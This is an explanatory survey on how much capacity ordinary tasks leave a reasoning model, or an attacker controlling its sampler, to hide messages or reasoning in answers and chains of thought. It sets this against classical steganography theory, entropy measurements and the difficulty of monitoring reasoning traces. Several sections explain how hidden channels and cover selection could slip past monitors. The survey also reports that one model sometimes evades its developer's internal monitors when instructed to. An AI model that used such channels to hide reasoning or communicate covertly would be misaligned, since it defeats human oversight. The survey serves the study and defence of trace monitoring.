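# Which ordinary tasks give a reasoning model the most room to hide information

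## What it means to hide information in an ordinary answer

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an onlooker doesn't suspect the message is there. Encryption scrambles a message's content but doesn't hide the fact that people are communicating, and sometimes that fact alone exposes them. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) mentions a British police force that found encrypting its radio traffic was not enough, because criminals noticed encrypted signals nearby and reacted to them.

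Hiding information in ordinary text is an old subject, but language models have given it new practical importance. They write a great deal of text, people and programs check that text for trouble, and nearly all of it could reasonably have been written differently. Wherever a writer had a choice, the option chosen can carry information. A request for a bedtime story leaves far more choice than a request for the capital of France, which leaves almost none.

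### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the field its standard story in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate jail cells and want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through the warden, Willie, who allows the correspondence as long as he can read it and it looks harmless. If he spots a cipher, he puts them both in solitary confinement. So they have to hide the plan in an innocent-looking letter, called the covertext. By convention, Willie knows their method and lacks only the secret key they share.

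Anderson and Petitcolas explain that Simmons used the story to disguise a problem that was then classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties, because he wanted academics to work on it. The United States and the Soviet Union each planned to place sensors in the other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was allowed to report how many missiles there were but not where they were, and each side had to consider whether the other's equipment could smuggle out forbidden information along with what was permitted.

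Simmons (1985) describes the smallest version of the trick in a follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. He supposes that every approved message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. An inspector who decrypts either form finds exactly the agreed message and correctly concludes that it contains nothing extra. But the receiver can tell the two forms apart, so the sender can convey one additional bit by choosing which form to send, a choice the inspector has no reason to care about.

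A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, to which the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

For a deployed language model, the covertext is whatever the model writes while doing its job. The warden is the monitor, the person or (more often) the program that checks the model's text for trouble. The receiver could be an outside accomplice, a second model, or the same model rereading its own words a little later. Older chatbots produced only an answer, but a reasoning model also produces a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such a model can write a long chain of thought before it responds to the user. This trace is a second covertext, often much longer than the answer.

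Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues make much the same comparison with the jail in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), and they identify a place where it fails. Classical detection compares a suspect letter with a known reference for innocent letters. Nobody has such a reference for reasoning traces. Collecting clean traces would require already knowing which traces are clean, and ordinary traces differ so much between models that a reference from one may be useless for another.

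### Tokens, sampling and bits

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write the conversion as

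$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. The draw relies on pseudorandom numbers that grow from a starting value, the seed. In principle the same model, prompt and seed therefore give the same text every time. In practice small numerical differences in the hardware cause occasional mismatches.

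Entropy measures how much choice those probabilities leave. It is the average number of bits needed to record which option came out:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An email might open with any of four greetings. If all four are equally likely, two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the one that appears, and the entropy is 2 bits. If the model instead gives "Hello" a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, even though there are still four options. The number of possible texts is therefore a poor guide to how much room there is to hide information, because the model may hardly ever write most of them.

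Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy. When a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by one, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the entropy drops to 0.53 bits.

The entropy of a text is the sum of the entropy at each step, given the words already written. Ten choices like the one among four equally likely greetings add up to 20 bits, enough to pick out one item in a list of a million. A 128-bit cryptographic key would need 64 such choices. Stealing the model's own weights, the numbers that make up the model, would take far more. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a one-terabyte file, which is eight trillion bits.

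This discussion concerns the most that a sender could hide. A message hidden in text that keeps exactly its usual statistics cannot contain more information than the text's entropy. Finding the capacity under a stated limit on detection requires separate theorems, and a given sender may be able to use only a small part of that capacity.

### Who is doing the hiding

The sender is the part of the prisoners' story that fits a reasoning model least well. Alice could be an attacker who takes over the server, a person who types a prompt or the model itself, and these senders don't have the same room to hide information.

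An attacker who controls the server, which holds the weights and runs the sampler, can ignore the random draw and choose among the plausible tokens directly. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, note that the owner can monitor this channel and limit its rate but cannot close it, because a server has to send its customers something. No other attacker can get as close to the maximum amount of hidden information. Rinberg and colleagues report that schemes of this type can hide almost as many bits as the response has entropy. But the tokens are no longer the ones the model and its seed would have produced, so the owner can look for the attack with a fixed-seed check, which means running the same prompt again on a trusted machine and comparing the tokens.

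A person who hides information by instructing the model usually can't control how it samples tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists the sender who can only submit requests and read the results among the main changes that large models have brought to the field. Before that, most methods altered a finished text, which leaves little room because too many changes make the text read oddly. A sender who can only submit requests depends on the model to follow the instruction and still write something passable, so the model's skill limits how much can be hidden well before the entropy does. But this sender also picks the task, and can ask for a short story, which has more room for hidden information than a sum, when either would look natural.

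The model shapes the probabilities, but the sampler draws the token. If the model leaves two tokens equally likely, chance decides between them, and the result carries no message from the model. To send a message, the model has to make one token much more likely than it would otherwise have been, which removes some of the randomness that made the position useful. A fixed-seed check can't detect this, because each token is the one that honest sampling from the model's probabilities would have produced. Rinberg and colleagues state that their defence does not cover a model that leaks information through its own intended behaviour.

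Limited memory also makes it harder for a model to hide information. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study text generators that produce one token at a time with fresh randomness at each step. Each step can reread all the text so far, but private information, such as the random numbers behind an earlier choice, is lost unless the generator passes it along in a separate store. They prove that a generator with a small store cannot set up certain kinds of covert cryptographic channel. The theorem does not by itself stop a model from passing on information already in the prompt or the weights, which are available at every step.

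### Hidden messages, hidden reasoning and traces that mislead in other ways

When a reasoning model plans a week of dinners, its trace could go wrong in several ways, and only some of them require room in the text to hide information.

A hidden message is information that already existed and is carried by the text, such as a password from earlier in the conversation concealed in a dinner plan. In hidden reasoning, the model uses the text to work something out. It might calculate somebody's tax bill by disguising each intermediate figure in the dinner plan and reading it back to get the next. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) draws this distinction and reports that models learn hidden messaging readily but hidden reasoning only with much more difficulty. A trace may also break down into fragments that no reader can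 follow, which the paper calls encoded reasoning. A monitor can at least detect that such a trace is illegible. Finally, an unfaithful trace is clear but untrue. For example, the trace might give heart health as the reason for serving fish on Tuesday when the deciding factor was a hint in the user's prompt.

A text with no entropy, meaning no spare choices, can still contain a false explanation, so a rigid task doesn't protect against unfaithfulness. Nor does it protect against reasoning that is never written down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with no written reasoning. Limiting the spare choices in a text affects only two items in this list, hidden messages and reasoning hidden in the text.

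The labels vary between authors. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as the same thing, so a claim that models reason steganographically may refer to text that is merely unreadable. They also reproduce a passage from the trace of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, full of words in places where they make little sense. They cannot tell whether the passage was a harmless by-product of training or an attempt at encoding. How strange a text looks is weak evidence either way, because odd text often has an innocent cause and text that hides information well looks normal.

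Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had observed hidden reasoning in a production model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports no evidence of it in that model. Google DeepMind described the trace of its Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", as quoted by Davies and Bearman, who followed the developers' disclosures through October.

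It is less clear how reassuring this is. The developers' statements rest mainly on private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. Schulz and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the absence: training gives models little direct incentive to hide their reasoning, models have too little control over their own traces, or the skill is hard to learn. OpenAI's overview weakens the second reason. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its trace better than its predecessor did and sometimes evades OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to.

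### What makes one task roomier than another

Much of the difference between tasks comes down to open-endedness, length and stylistic freedom.

Open-endedness is the range of different contents that would satisfy the request. A bedtime story is very open-ended because thousands of plots would be acceptable, while a question about the capital of France has only one correct answer. Stylistic freedom is the range of wordings for the same content. A task can have a lot of either one and little of the other. A translator has to keep the meaning of the original but can usually phrase a sentence several ways. A request for ten made-up customer names to test a database leaves little room to vary the style, but the model has to choose each name arbitrarily.

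A longer answer gives a model more room to hide information only if the task leaves it choices about what to write. A limerick offers more room than a table of the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10,000, even though the table runs to tens of thousands of tokens, because the table leaves no choices once the request fixes its layout.

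## What classical steganography says about choosing a cover

Most of the early theory of steganography concerns photographs and sound recordings, because people wanted to hide things in those files. The theory applies to text with few changes, since it depends on probabilities and hardly at all on the type of cover. It matters a great deal whether the sender starts with a finished cover or writes a new one.

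### Adding a message to a finished cover

Suppose Alice has a holiday photograph and wants to hide an encrypted message in it. Good encryption makes the message look like random bits that have nothing to do with the picture. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that the entropies then add up:

$$H(S) = H(C) + H(E)$$

Here $C$ is the finished cover, $E$ is the embedded message and $S$ is the stegotext that Alice sends. If pictures from her camera have a million bits of entropy and her message has 5,000, the stegotext has 1,005,000 bits. A warden who knew the exact entropy of the cover could catch her by measuring the entropy of the stegotext.

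Alice can avoid detection in two ways. She can keep the message smaller than the error in the warden's measurement. If he can only estimate the entropy to within 1%, he will miss 5,000 extra bits. Or she can first run a noise filter that removes 5,000 bits of meaningless grain from the picture, then put the message in its place. Both methods are difficult because Alice rarely knows how good the warden is. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a copyright mark hidden in a 1997 recording, which has to withstand a pirate with the technology of 2047.

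The variety of a cover matters as well as its size. In a book cipher, the sender writes a message as a list of pointers to words in a book that both parties own, so 78216 might mean page 78, paragraph 2, word 16. She must avoid using the same word twice, or even two words close together. A repetitive book has a lower capacity because she can use a smaller share of its words before the context starts to give her away. For example, a long book of near-identical legal clauses may have less capacity than a short novel.

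### Choices that make no difference

Anderson and Petitcolas derive a limit on capacity from data compression. They put two covers in the same equivalence class if both have the same meaning or effect. A lossy compressor can keep one member of each class and discard the others, while a lossless compressor has to record which member it received. The extra bits in the lossless file describe differences that don't change the meaning or effect, and the capacity is at most the difference between the two file sizes.

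Their example is a cartographer who draws a small map from a more detailed one. A real coastline has far more wiggles than the small map can show, so the cartographer makes many arbitrary choices about which to keep. Suppose the map is equally good with or without each of 30 small inlets. If every decision is a coin toss, a lossless record of the decisions takes 30 bits and a lossy one can omit them all, so the inlets can hide at most 30 bits. If cartographers keep nine inlets out of ten, each decision has only 0.47 bits of entropy, and the maximum falls to about 14 bits.

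Programs contain similar choices, such as the order in which the code saves and restores registers. IBM used these "birthmarks" in court against people who had pirated its software. A spy ring that runs a news agency as a front has less freedom. It must report events reasonably truthfully, so it can mainly vary the wording and the selection of detail.

The difference between the two file sizes is only an upper limit, and the amount that Alice can safely hide may be much lower. For example, a writer can swap "is able to" for "can" without changing the meaning, but if ordinary writers choose "can" 95% of the time, each choice has only 0.29 bits of entropy. Hiding a full bit in each choice would mean using the two phrases equally often, which would stand out in a long document.

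### How a warden tells the difference

Two kinds of text can have the same entropy and look nothing alike, so entropy alone can't settle whether a warden will notice something. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, compares whole distributions instead. The warden sees a text and has to choose between two explanations. Either it is ordinary covertext, which follows a distribution $P_C$, or it is stegotext, which follows $P_S$. The distance between them is the relative entropy:

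$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_c P_C(c) \log_2 \frac{P_C(c)}{P_S(c)}$$

For each possible text $c$, the logarithm measures how much more likely an innocent sender is to produce the text than a guilty one, and the sum averages this over the texts an innocent sender produces. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

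This relative entropy, ε, limits how well any warden can detect hidden messages. A warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses a guilty one with a probability of at least $2^{-ε}$. That minimum is 93% at ε = 0.1 and about one in a thousand at ε = 10. The writer who splits evenly between "can" and "is able to" has a relative entropy of 0.71 bits per use. If the choices are independent, the relative entropies add, so after ten uses the total is 7.1 bits and the minimum is below 1%.

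Even a tiny change to the cover can reveal that it hides a message. Cachin imagines ordinary covers that are long random strings of bits, always with an even number of ones. If a sender changes at most two bits but leaves an odd number of ones, the warden catches her every time by counting the ones, however long the string is.

All this requires an accurate description of what is ordinary. Under the definition, a prisoner who sends random bits is perfectly secure as long as innocent prisoners send random bits too, though Cachin remarks that no warden would allow that. He also lets the distribution of ordinary messages depend on public information, such as the weather or the day's news. For a language model, the obvious example is the request, since a page about dragons is ordinary when the user asked for a fairy tale but very odd when they asked for help fixing a spreadsheet.

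### Writing the cover from scratch

A sender who generates the cover herself can hide as many bits as the cover has entropy without raising that entropy, even though the additive formula seems to mean that hiding a message always raises it.

Cachin describes an image for which Alice has a whole set of versions that look the same to the eye. She always sends one of them, and when she has nothing to hide, she picks it at random. If there are 1,024 equally likely versions, her choice has 10 bits of entropy. When she does have a message, she can use 10 encrypted bits to pick the version instead. Encrypted bits look random, so each version still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being sent, and the warden sees exactly the distribution he expects.

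This doesn't contradict the formula, which applies when the stegotext preserves every detail of a finished cover. The sum $H(C) + H(E)$ is the entropy of the cover and the message together, and the stegotext has that much entropy only if somebody with the key could recover both from it. Alice had not already chosen a version, so for that choice $H(C)$ is zero and $H(S)$ equals $H(E)$. The message replaces the randomness in her choice, whereas in the holiday photograph it added to the randomness already there.

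*Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2007) gives one formula for capacity that covers both altering an existing cover and writing a new one. It requires the stegotext to have exactly the same distribution as ordinary covers and limits how far it may differ from the original. If the warden only reads, the capacity per symbol is the largest value of $H(S \mid C)$ possible under these constraints, where $H(S \mid C)$ is the entropy of the stegotext for someone who already has the original cover. Suppose the cover is 1,000 random bits. If Alice may alter no more than 10% of them, she can hide 0.47 bits per position, or about 469 in all. If she may replace all of them, she can hide 1,000. In both cases, the warden sees 1,000 random bits, which have 1,000 bits of entropy.

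Anderson and Petitcolas had approached the same idea through compression. A perfect compressor for sound recordings would remove every regularity, so any string of bits, including an encrypted message, would decompress into a plausible recording. They concluded that where efficient compression exists, hiding information is usually either trivial or impossible. Nobody had such a compressor for prose in 1998, but a language model comes close for its own prose because it gives a probability for every possible next token.

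### Drawing covers until one fits

Many senders can get ordinary covers but don't know how probable each one is. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) studies such a sender. She can draw as many ordinary documents as she likes, much as a photographer can always take another picture of a city, but otherwise she knows only a lower limit on how much the documents vary. She keeps drawing until a document matches the next piece of her message under the shared key.

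If each piece is $w$ bits long, there are $2^w$ possible pieces, and a random document matches the right piece about once in $2^w$ draws. Dedić and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The sender needs at least $c \cdot 2^w$ draws per document sent, where $c$ approaches about 0.18 as the system becomes fully secure and reliable.

The number of draws Alice needs rises quickly as she hides more bits in each document. To send a 100-bit message at one bit per document, she needs 100 documents and about 200 draws. At 10 bits per document, she needs only 10 documents but about 1,024 draws for each, or 10,240 in all. At 20 bits, she needs five documents and over five million draws. Hiding all 100 bits in a single document would take about $10^{30}$ draws.

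Drawing more documents doesn't help if they vary too little. The limit depends on the min-entropy $h$, which is set by the most likely document. If that document turns up once in $2^h$ draws, the min-entropy is $h$ bits. In one of the systems that Dedić and colleagues construct, a document fails to convey its $w$-bit piece of the message with a probability of about $2^{w-h}$. If the most likely document turns up once in 4,096 draws, $h$ is 12, and an attempt to send 10 bits fails about one time in four. If it turns up half the time, $h$ is 1 and there is almost no room to hide information.

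A sender who can only draw samples and discard the unsuitable ones must draw exponentially more as the number of bits hidden in each sample grows. Someone who can only submit requests to a chatbot and choose among the replies faces this bound, and choosing one of a thousand bedtime stories can hide about 10 bits. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who can read the model's probabilities, because that attacker knows the distribution.

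### How much a longer cover helps

A sender who reproduces the ordinary distribution exactly can hide an amount of information proportional to the length of the cover. Wang and Moulin prove this for covers made of independent symbols. For example, a text with 10,000 independent choices between two equally likely options can hide 10,000 bits.

A sender who gets the distribution slightly wrong does much worse because, as Anderson and Petitcolas had noticed, more stegotext also gives the warden better statistics. They noted that the safe rate might even fall to zero, as other researchers had found with covert channels in operating systems. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives the precise result, the square root law, which states that the safe payload of an imperfect system grows only with the square root of the cover's length.

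In the same 10,000 even choices, innocent writers pick option A half the time, but Alice picks it 60% of the time in the positions she uses. The warden counts the As. An innocent text has about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If Alice uses 500 positions, she adds 50 As on average, which he could easily put down to chance. In a text with a million choices, the innocent count is about 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so she can use 5,000 positions at the same risk. A text 100 times as long therefore holds only 10 times as much hidden information. If she still used 5% of the positions, she would add 5,000 As, or ten standard deviations, and the warden would be practically certain that she was hiding something.

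| Choices in the text | Bits an exact sender can hide | Positions an inexact sender can use | Share of positions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

According to the theorem in Ker's slides, as covers get longer, a detector can become arbitrarily accurate if the payload grows faster than the square root of the cover's length, while every detector becomes nearly useless if the payload grows more slowly. The simplest proof assumes that the parts of a cover are independent, which is false for text. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended it to Markov chains, in which each element depends on the one before, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). They note that the safe rate also tends to vanish when a sender spreads the message over many covers, so splitting one long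 text into many short ones does not avoid the limit.

Measurements on photographs agree fairly well with the square root law. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, measured the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate constant as JPEG images got bigger. The payload grew as image size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54, compared with the law's prediction of 0.5.

Researchers have disagreed about how widely the law applies. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, trace the conflict between linear and square-root results to different ideas of what counts as a realistic hiding method, and recommend taking the square-root results "with a pinch of salt". In their model, Alice signals over a noisy line, and how much she can hide depends on what the warden knows about the noise. If everybody knows the exact noise level, she can safely send a number of bits proportional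 to the square root of the transmission's length. If the noise level could lie anywhere in a certain range, she can safely send a number proportional to the length itself, because the warden may mistake her signal for a slightly noisier line.

An attacker who controls a language model's sampler is the sender who can match the distribution exactly. A model that has to shift its own probabilities, without controlling the random draw, will probably get the distribution somewhat wrong, so the square root law seems the better guess, though these theorems don't cover that sender. A monitor of reasoning traces resembles the warden who is unsure of the noise level because, as Anwar and colleagues pointed out, nobody has a clean reference for what innocent traces look like.

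Real wardens also detect less than an ideal warden would. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, calculated the most that a sender could hide from the best possible detector. Their limit follows the square root law and is far below the payloads that practical image schemes achieve against existing detectors.

### Textured pictures and flat ones

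If Alice slightly changes one pixel in a clear blue sky, its neighbours show what it should have been, but in a picture of gravel they give little clue. *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson, 1996) describes programs that check how much the brightness varies around each pixel and skip the pixel if the variation is very low, as in flat colour, or very high, as on a sharp boundary.

Later methods assign a penalty to changing each pixel. According to *Natural Steganography* (Bas, 2016), the penalty is low for pixels that are hard to predict, usually in textured areas, and high in smooth areas and, to some extent, along edges. The software then hides the message using the changes with the lowest total penalty. Unpredictability plays the same role here as entropy does in text.

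Cover selection applies this thinking to whole pictures. The sender scores each picture in a collection and chooses the one with the best score. According to Chahine and Kim (2024), in *Neural Cover Selection for Image Steganography*, the scores are usually based on how many numbers in a JPEG file the sender could modify, on visual quality, or on capacity estimated from the complexity of the image. They object that these scores have no clear connection to how well the hiding works.

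Another method adjusts the picture instead. One neural network hides a random message in the picture and another reads it back, while an image generator gradually redraws the picture to reduce the reading errors. In tests on ten kinds of subject with 4 hidden bits per pixel, the better generator reduced the error rate from 2.48% to 1.01% for robins but only from 2.29% to 1.85% for drilling platforms. The average reduction across all ten subjects was about a third.

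The subjects differed by much more than that. Before any adjustment, the error rate was 0.17% for lady's slipper orchids and nearly fifteen times that for robins. Part of the gap may come from the networks, which Chahine and Kim trained separately for each subject. Busier pictures, with more edges and higher entropy, tended to have fewer errors. But these error rates measure whether the receiver gets the message, and a cover that improves reception doesn't necessarily make the message harder to detect.

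A sender can also choose a picture and leave it untouched, so there is no alteration to find. Wang and Moulin describe a version of this that is perfectly secure for any kind of cover but far too slow for long messages. In *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2019) dismiss pure selection as impractical because its payload is so low.

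### When the choice gives the sender away

A sender who is too selective about covers can be detected even if every picture is genuine and unaltered. In Cachin's definition, $P_S$ is the distribution of everything Alice sends, so picking only good covers changes it. Suppose one in five of the photographs that people send is heavily textured, and Alice sends only those because she has read that texture is safer. One textured photograph would not be suspicious, but an innocent sender would send ten in a row only about one time in ten million.

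The warden has to judge the sender's output as a whole to notice this. In what Ker calls pooled steganalysis, the warden combines evidence from many objects into one decision, while the sender decides how to spread the message among them. In 2010, Ker still listed good pooling strategies as unknown.

The warden also needs to know what is normal for this particular sender. Pictures from a single camera or Flickr user vary enormously, but Bas notes that other researchers have managed to tell such sources apart. The warden could therefore use Alice's past pictures as a baseline, and a sudden switch to pictures of gravel would stand out.

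Bas's own method has a similar weakness. It hides the message in noise that makes a picture look as if the camera had used a higher ISO setting (greater sensitivity to light). He reports hiding large payloads that his detection tests missed. The result resembles a real kind of photograph, but not the kind Alice started with. A warden who knew that she always used the lowest setting might wonder why she had changed it.

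Alice could send her usual mix of pictures and hide information only in the textured ones. Her choice of pictures would then reveal nothing, but she would gain much less, because only ten of her fifty photographs are good covers and she still has to send the other forty.

### Who chooses a language model's covers

Wang and Moulin point out that a sender often has little or no choice of cover. For example, a security office may want to put hidden identifiers in documents that other people wrote. A language model is usually in a similar position. A user asks for a summary of a tax form, or an operator (a company that builds the model into its own product) restricts it to questions about deliveries, and the model can hide only as much as that task allows. Anyone would notice if it switched to a different kind of text to get more room, such as by answering a question about a late parcel with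 a short story.

Agents are models that use tools to carry out longer jobs with less supervision, and they choose some of their own tasks. An agent repairing a program might decide to write a design note or brief a second agent, and either could leave more room to hide information than the repair. A monitor could treat that decision as evidence of hiding, as the warden does when he sees ten textured photographs. This would require data on how often agents write design notes on similar jobs, and one job seldom contains enough of these decisions to tell a pattern from chance.

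## Measuring how much freedom a model's text contains

The classical results depend on the entropy of the cover, which nobody can calculate exactly for a photograph or a handwritten letter. For a language model's text, researchers can estimate this entropy from the next-token probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the estimate as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step.

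### From branching factor to bits

Suppose a model's response to some prompt is $N$ tokens long and has $H$ bits of entropy. Predicting it is then as hard as guessing which of $2^H$ equally likely texts will appear. Yang and colleagues picture these texts as the tips of a tree that splits into the same number of branches, $B$, at every step. After $N$ steps the tree has $B^N$ tips, so

$$B^N = 2^H \qquad \text{and} \qquad H = N \log_2 B$$

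$N \log_2 B$ is also the most bits the text can hide while keeping its usual statistics. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) gives the formal version, in which the entropy of the response limits the size of any undetectable payload, so a model with no randomness can't carry one.

With a branching factor of 1.2, each token has 0.26 bits of entropy, and a 1,000-token response has 263 bits. With a branching factor of 4, each token has 2 bits, and the same length of response has 2,000.

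| Branching factor | Bits per token | Ceiling for 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 263 bits | 487 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 bits | 128 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,000 bits | 64 |
| 12 | 3.58 | 3,585 bits | 36 |

Doubling a text's length doubles the maximum number of bits it can hide, but doubling its branching factor adds only one bit per token. A long, predictable text can therefore hide more than a short, free one. For example, 1,000 tokens at a branching factor of 1.2 can hide at most about 263 bits, compared with 200 bits for 100 tokens at a branching factor of 4.

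The formula is exact when every response has the same length. Real responses vary in length, and Yang and colleagues' estimate weights them all equally regardless of length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured total entropy directly, including the uncertainty about where a response will stop. They took 100 responses to each of 100 prompts from three small open models. For school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a branching factor of 1.51 and an implied average length of about 191 tokens. The formula gives 114 bits, but the measured total was 156. Longer solutions tended to have more entropy per token, and equal weighting undercounts them.

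Sampling errors also tend to make the estimate too low. Fifty samples miss many rare responses, so Yang and colleagues advise treating their branching factors as lower bounds. A ceiling calculated from them is a good estimate, but a monitor shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

An average also does not show where the choices are. Yang and colleagues compare two kinds of two-token text, each with four equally likely versions. In one, each token is a choice between two options. In the other, the first token is a choice among four options and determines the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. Real text is closer to the second kind. In *L² · M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) found an average of 1.15 bits per token in stories by an older Llama model, with no choice at about 40% of positions.

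### What training and length do to the branching factor

Yang and colleagues compared models in Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Each family includes base models, which have only learned to predict text, and aligned models, which were trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The five tasks were answering exam questions, writing about a topic without using banned words, writing news, writing stories and continuing random strings. For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1.0. They used top-p sampling with $p$ set to 0.9, which keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

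Alignment training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5, or 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The drop could be larger at the start of a response, from about 12 to 1.2 (3.6 bits per token to 0.26). Since nearly every deployed assistant has had this kind of training, figures from base models greatly overstate how much room an assistant's text has for hidden information.

The predictable paths seem to exist in the base model already. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had a large base model write most of a response, but a small aligned model supplied a word whenever the base model's own prediction was uncertain. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor fell quickly afterwards. A stock opening such as "Sure" may be enough to make the rest of a response predictable.

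The branching factor also usually fell as a response went on, even for random strings, which have no plot or argument to narrow the choices. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's own output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model went back to generating from its own output. This happened in both base and aligned models, so alignment training can't be the whole cause. Unexpected feedback from an agent's environment can similarly raise the branching factor.

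Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), however, found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that entropy per token rose along the text when they sampled from base models without discarding any tokens. They suggest that a model occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which makes its predictions of later tokens less certain. Top-p sampling removes most such tokens, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and entropy per token declined in their base models but stayed steadier in the tuned ones. In a deployed assistant, later tokens therefore probably add somewhat less room to hide information than early ones, but they still add some.

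Tuning can lower a model's branching factor and still raise the total entropy of its responses if it makes them longer. In Gemma-3-12B, tuning cut the branching factor for stories by three quarters but raised their total entropy by 29%, because the tuned model wrote longer ones. But on maths problems, tuning lowered total entropy in all three model families that Cheng and colleagues tested.

All these figures come from open models released between 2023 and 2025, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. They are better evidence about how training and length affect the freedom in a model's text than about exactly how much freedom a leading model of late 2026 has.

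### Why figures from different settings don't compare

Temperature and truncation (discarding unlikely tokens) can change the branching factor as much as changing the task can. Suppose a model gives five possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12%, 5% and 3%. If no tokens are discarded, the entropy is 1.76 bits and the branching factor is 3.4. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the first three tokens and lowers the branching factor to 2.6. If the operator also lowers the temperature to 0.6, top-p sampling keeps only two tokens and the branching factor is 1.8. The entropy is then 0.88 bits, half the original, even though the model and prompt are the same.

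Yang and colleagues warn that their results at a temperature of 0.6 are hard to compare with those at 1.0. In a separate test on science and maths questions at the lower temperature, the base version of Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and the aligned version 1.28. Taken alone, these figures could misleadingly suggest that alignment training has little effect on the branching factor.

The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. If a text has 200 bits of entropy and one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens, the branching factor is 4. If another splits it into 80, the branching factor is 5.7, but the text has the same room for hidden information. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing raw branching factors only within a model family. Across families, total bits for the same task are a safer measure.

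Estimates that don't use the model's probabilities are even harder to compare. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, calculated entropy from patterns in millions of words of finished text and reported about 0.6 bits per word for language models, against 0.72 for written American English. Temperature had little effect on the estimates, and at a temperature of 1.5 the method gave negative entropies, which are impossible. Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples were probably too small. The 0.6 figure therefore can't be converted into a branching factor with any confidence.

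### Total entropy, wording entropy and usable capacity

Total entropy counts every way in which a response could have differed, including differences in what it tells the reader. Suppose a model recommends one of eight equally likely dishes and has 32 equally likely ways to word each recommendation. There are 256 possible responses, so the total entropy is 8 bits. Three of those bits determine the dish and five determine the wording. In general,

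$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{content}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{content})$$

The last term is the entropy left once the content is fixed. It corresponds to the choices within one of Anderson and Petitcolas's equivalence classes. If the user has already decided on grilled trout, only these five bits remain.

The branching factor doesn't separate entropy in wording from entropy in meaning, because it treats a synonym and a change of dish alike. Yang and colleagues point to methods that group sampled responses by meaning and then measure the entropy across the groups. Subtracting that entropy from the total would give an estimate of the wording entropy, though the estimate depends on how finely the method distinguishes meanings.

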